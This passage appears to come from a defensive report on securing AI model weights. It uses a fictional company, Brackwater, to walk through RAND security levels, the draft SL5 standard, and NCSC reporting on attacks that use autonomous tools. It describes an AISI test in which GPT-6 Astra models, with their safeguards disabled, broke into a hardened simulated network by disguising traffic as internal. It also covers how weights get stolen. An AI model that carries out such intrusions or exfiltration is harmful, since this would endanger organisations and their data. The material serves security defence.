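| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Security keys for sensitive access, weights kept only on servers, a record of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, decoys |
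| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The Friday intruder was an opportunist, so SL2 security should have stopped them. At that level, RAND is mainly concerned about blind spots. It recommends that companies keep every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, because a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

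A small company can borrow SL3's idea of letting authorised people use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A data scientist at Brackwater who wants to test the claims model needs only its answers, so she could send test forms to the inference server without having access to the weights file. Removing the notebook role's access to the model store would have had little effect on her work and would have stopped the last step of the intrusion.

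The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works better for large models. If a connection carries at most one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about eleven and a half days. Frontier models had already reached terabytes in 2024. A 16-gigabyte model, a plausible size for Brackwater's, would take under four and a half hours. RAND's experts disagreed about this control. Some thought it extremely useful with little harm to normal work, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, though they mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2.

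Limiting the speed of data transfers also does not protect the methods behind a model, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to these methods.

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of what it would require. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people with years to work and up to a billion dollars. They propose a network with no outside connections, containing smaller enclaves for the weights. Each enclave sits in one building, and physical limits on its connections should prevent a theft even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. They want companies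 to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to that draft, but it commits neither company. The laboratories' public promises are vaguer. In 2024 RAND found that their voluntary safety policies tied security to a model's abilities without yet setting out concrete measures. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. When OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached that level, it said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Outsiders can't easily check what such statements mean in practice. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* observed that companies do not publish which RAND level they meet. Keeping weights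 off laptops is an SL2 measure, but she said some were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected that to become rarer.

### Attackers with automated tools

The Friday intruder worked at a human pace, taking half an hour between testing the key and using it. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use autonomous tools, many of them built for legitimate security testing. Anyone can download some of these tools for free and run them on a cheap open model. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the incidents led to break-ins and disrupted services, and weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years now come to light within minutes.

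The weaknesses are old. Infosecurity Magazine lists default or leaked credentials, badly protected APIs and configuration mistakes. CyberScoop reported the agency's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. This suggests that the controls work but that many organisations don't have them.

ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that, in the NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. The first three are also initial access techniques in ATLAS. The figure covers organisations of every kind, so it doesn't show how often each route leads into a machine learning system. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that the agency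 saw no new class of attack created by the use of AI in real attacks.

AISI's December 2026 test went further, with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders had hardened it and had not planted a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a network connection and no login, and had to obtain an administrator's scrambled password from the research part of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the results:

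| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test is more informative about movement inside a network than about getting into one. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. Brackwater's training cluster would fail in the same way, since it trusts any traffic that appears to come from the private network.

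AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network had no cloud identity provider, so the result doesn't show how the models would perform against roles, short-lived tokens and passkeys. AISI's exercise on its own AWS platform is closer to Brackwater's situation, but it too began with the attacker already inside. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside starting points.

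Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He expects open models, which no provider can switch off, to reach similar ability during 2027. His advice includes installing fixes within hours instead of days and cutting unnecessary exposure to the internet.

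Faster attacks call for mostly the same controls, but they change how useful each one is. If a model began an attack at 18:00 on a Friday and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, it would finish at about 09:25 on Saturday. A narrower role works equally well at any hour, but a log that an engineer reads on Monday, or a revocation that waits for her, would be too late to stop the attack.

Defenders could automate their response too, but they have more to lose from a mistake, which Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Attackers can break things without consequence, but a defender who cuts off the wrong system stops the business. He suggests ranking defensive actions by risk and automating the safest first. At Brackwater, a program could disable any notebook key as soon as an unfamiliar address uses it, which on that Friday would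 have been at 16:58. A false alarm would at worst inconvenience a data scientist. An engineer would still need to decide whether to disable the web application's key, because doing so would stop the replies to claimants.
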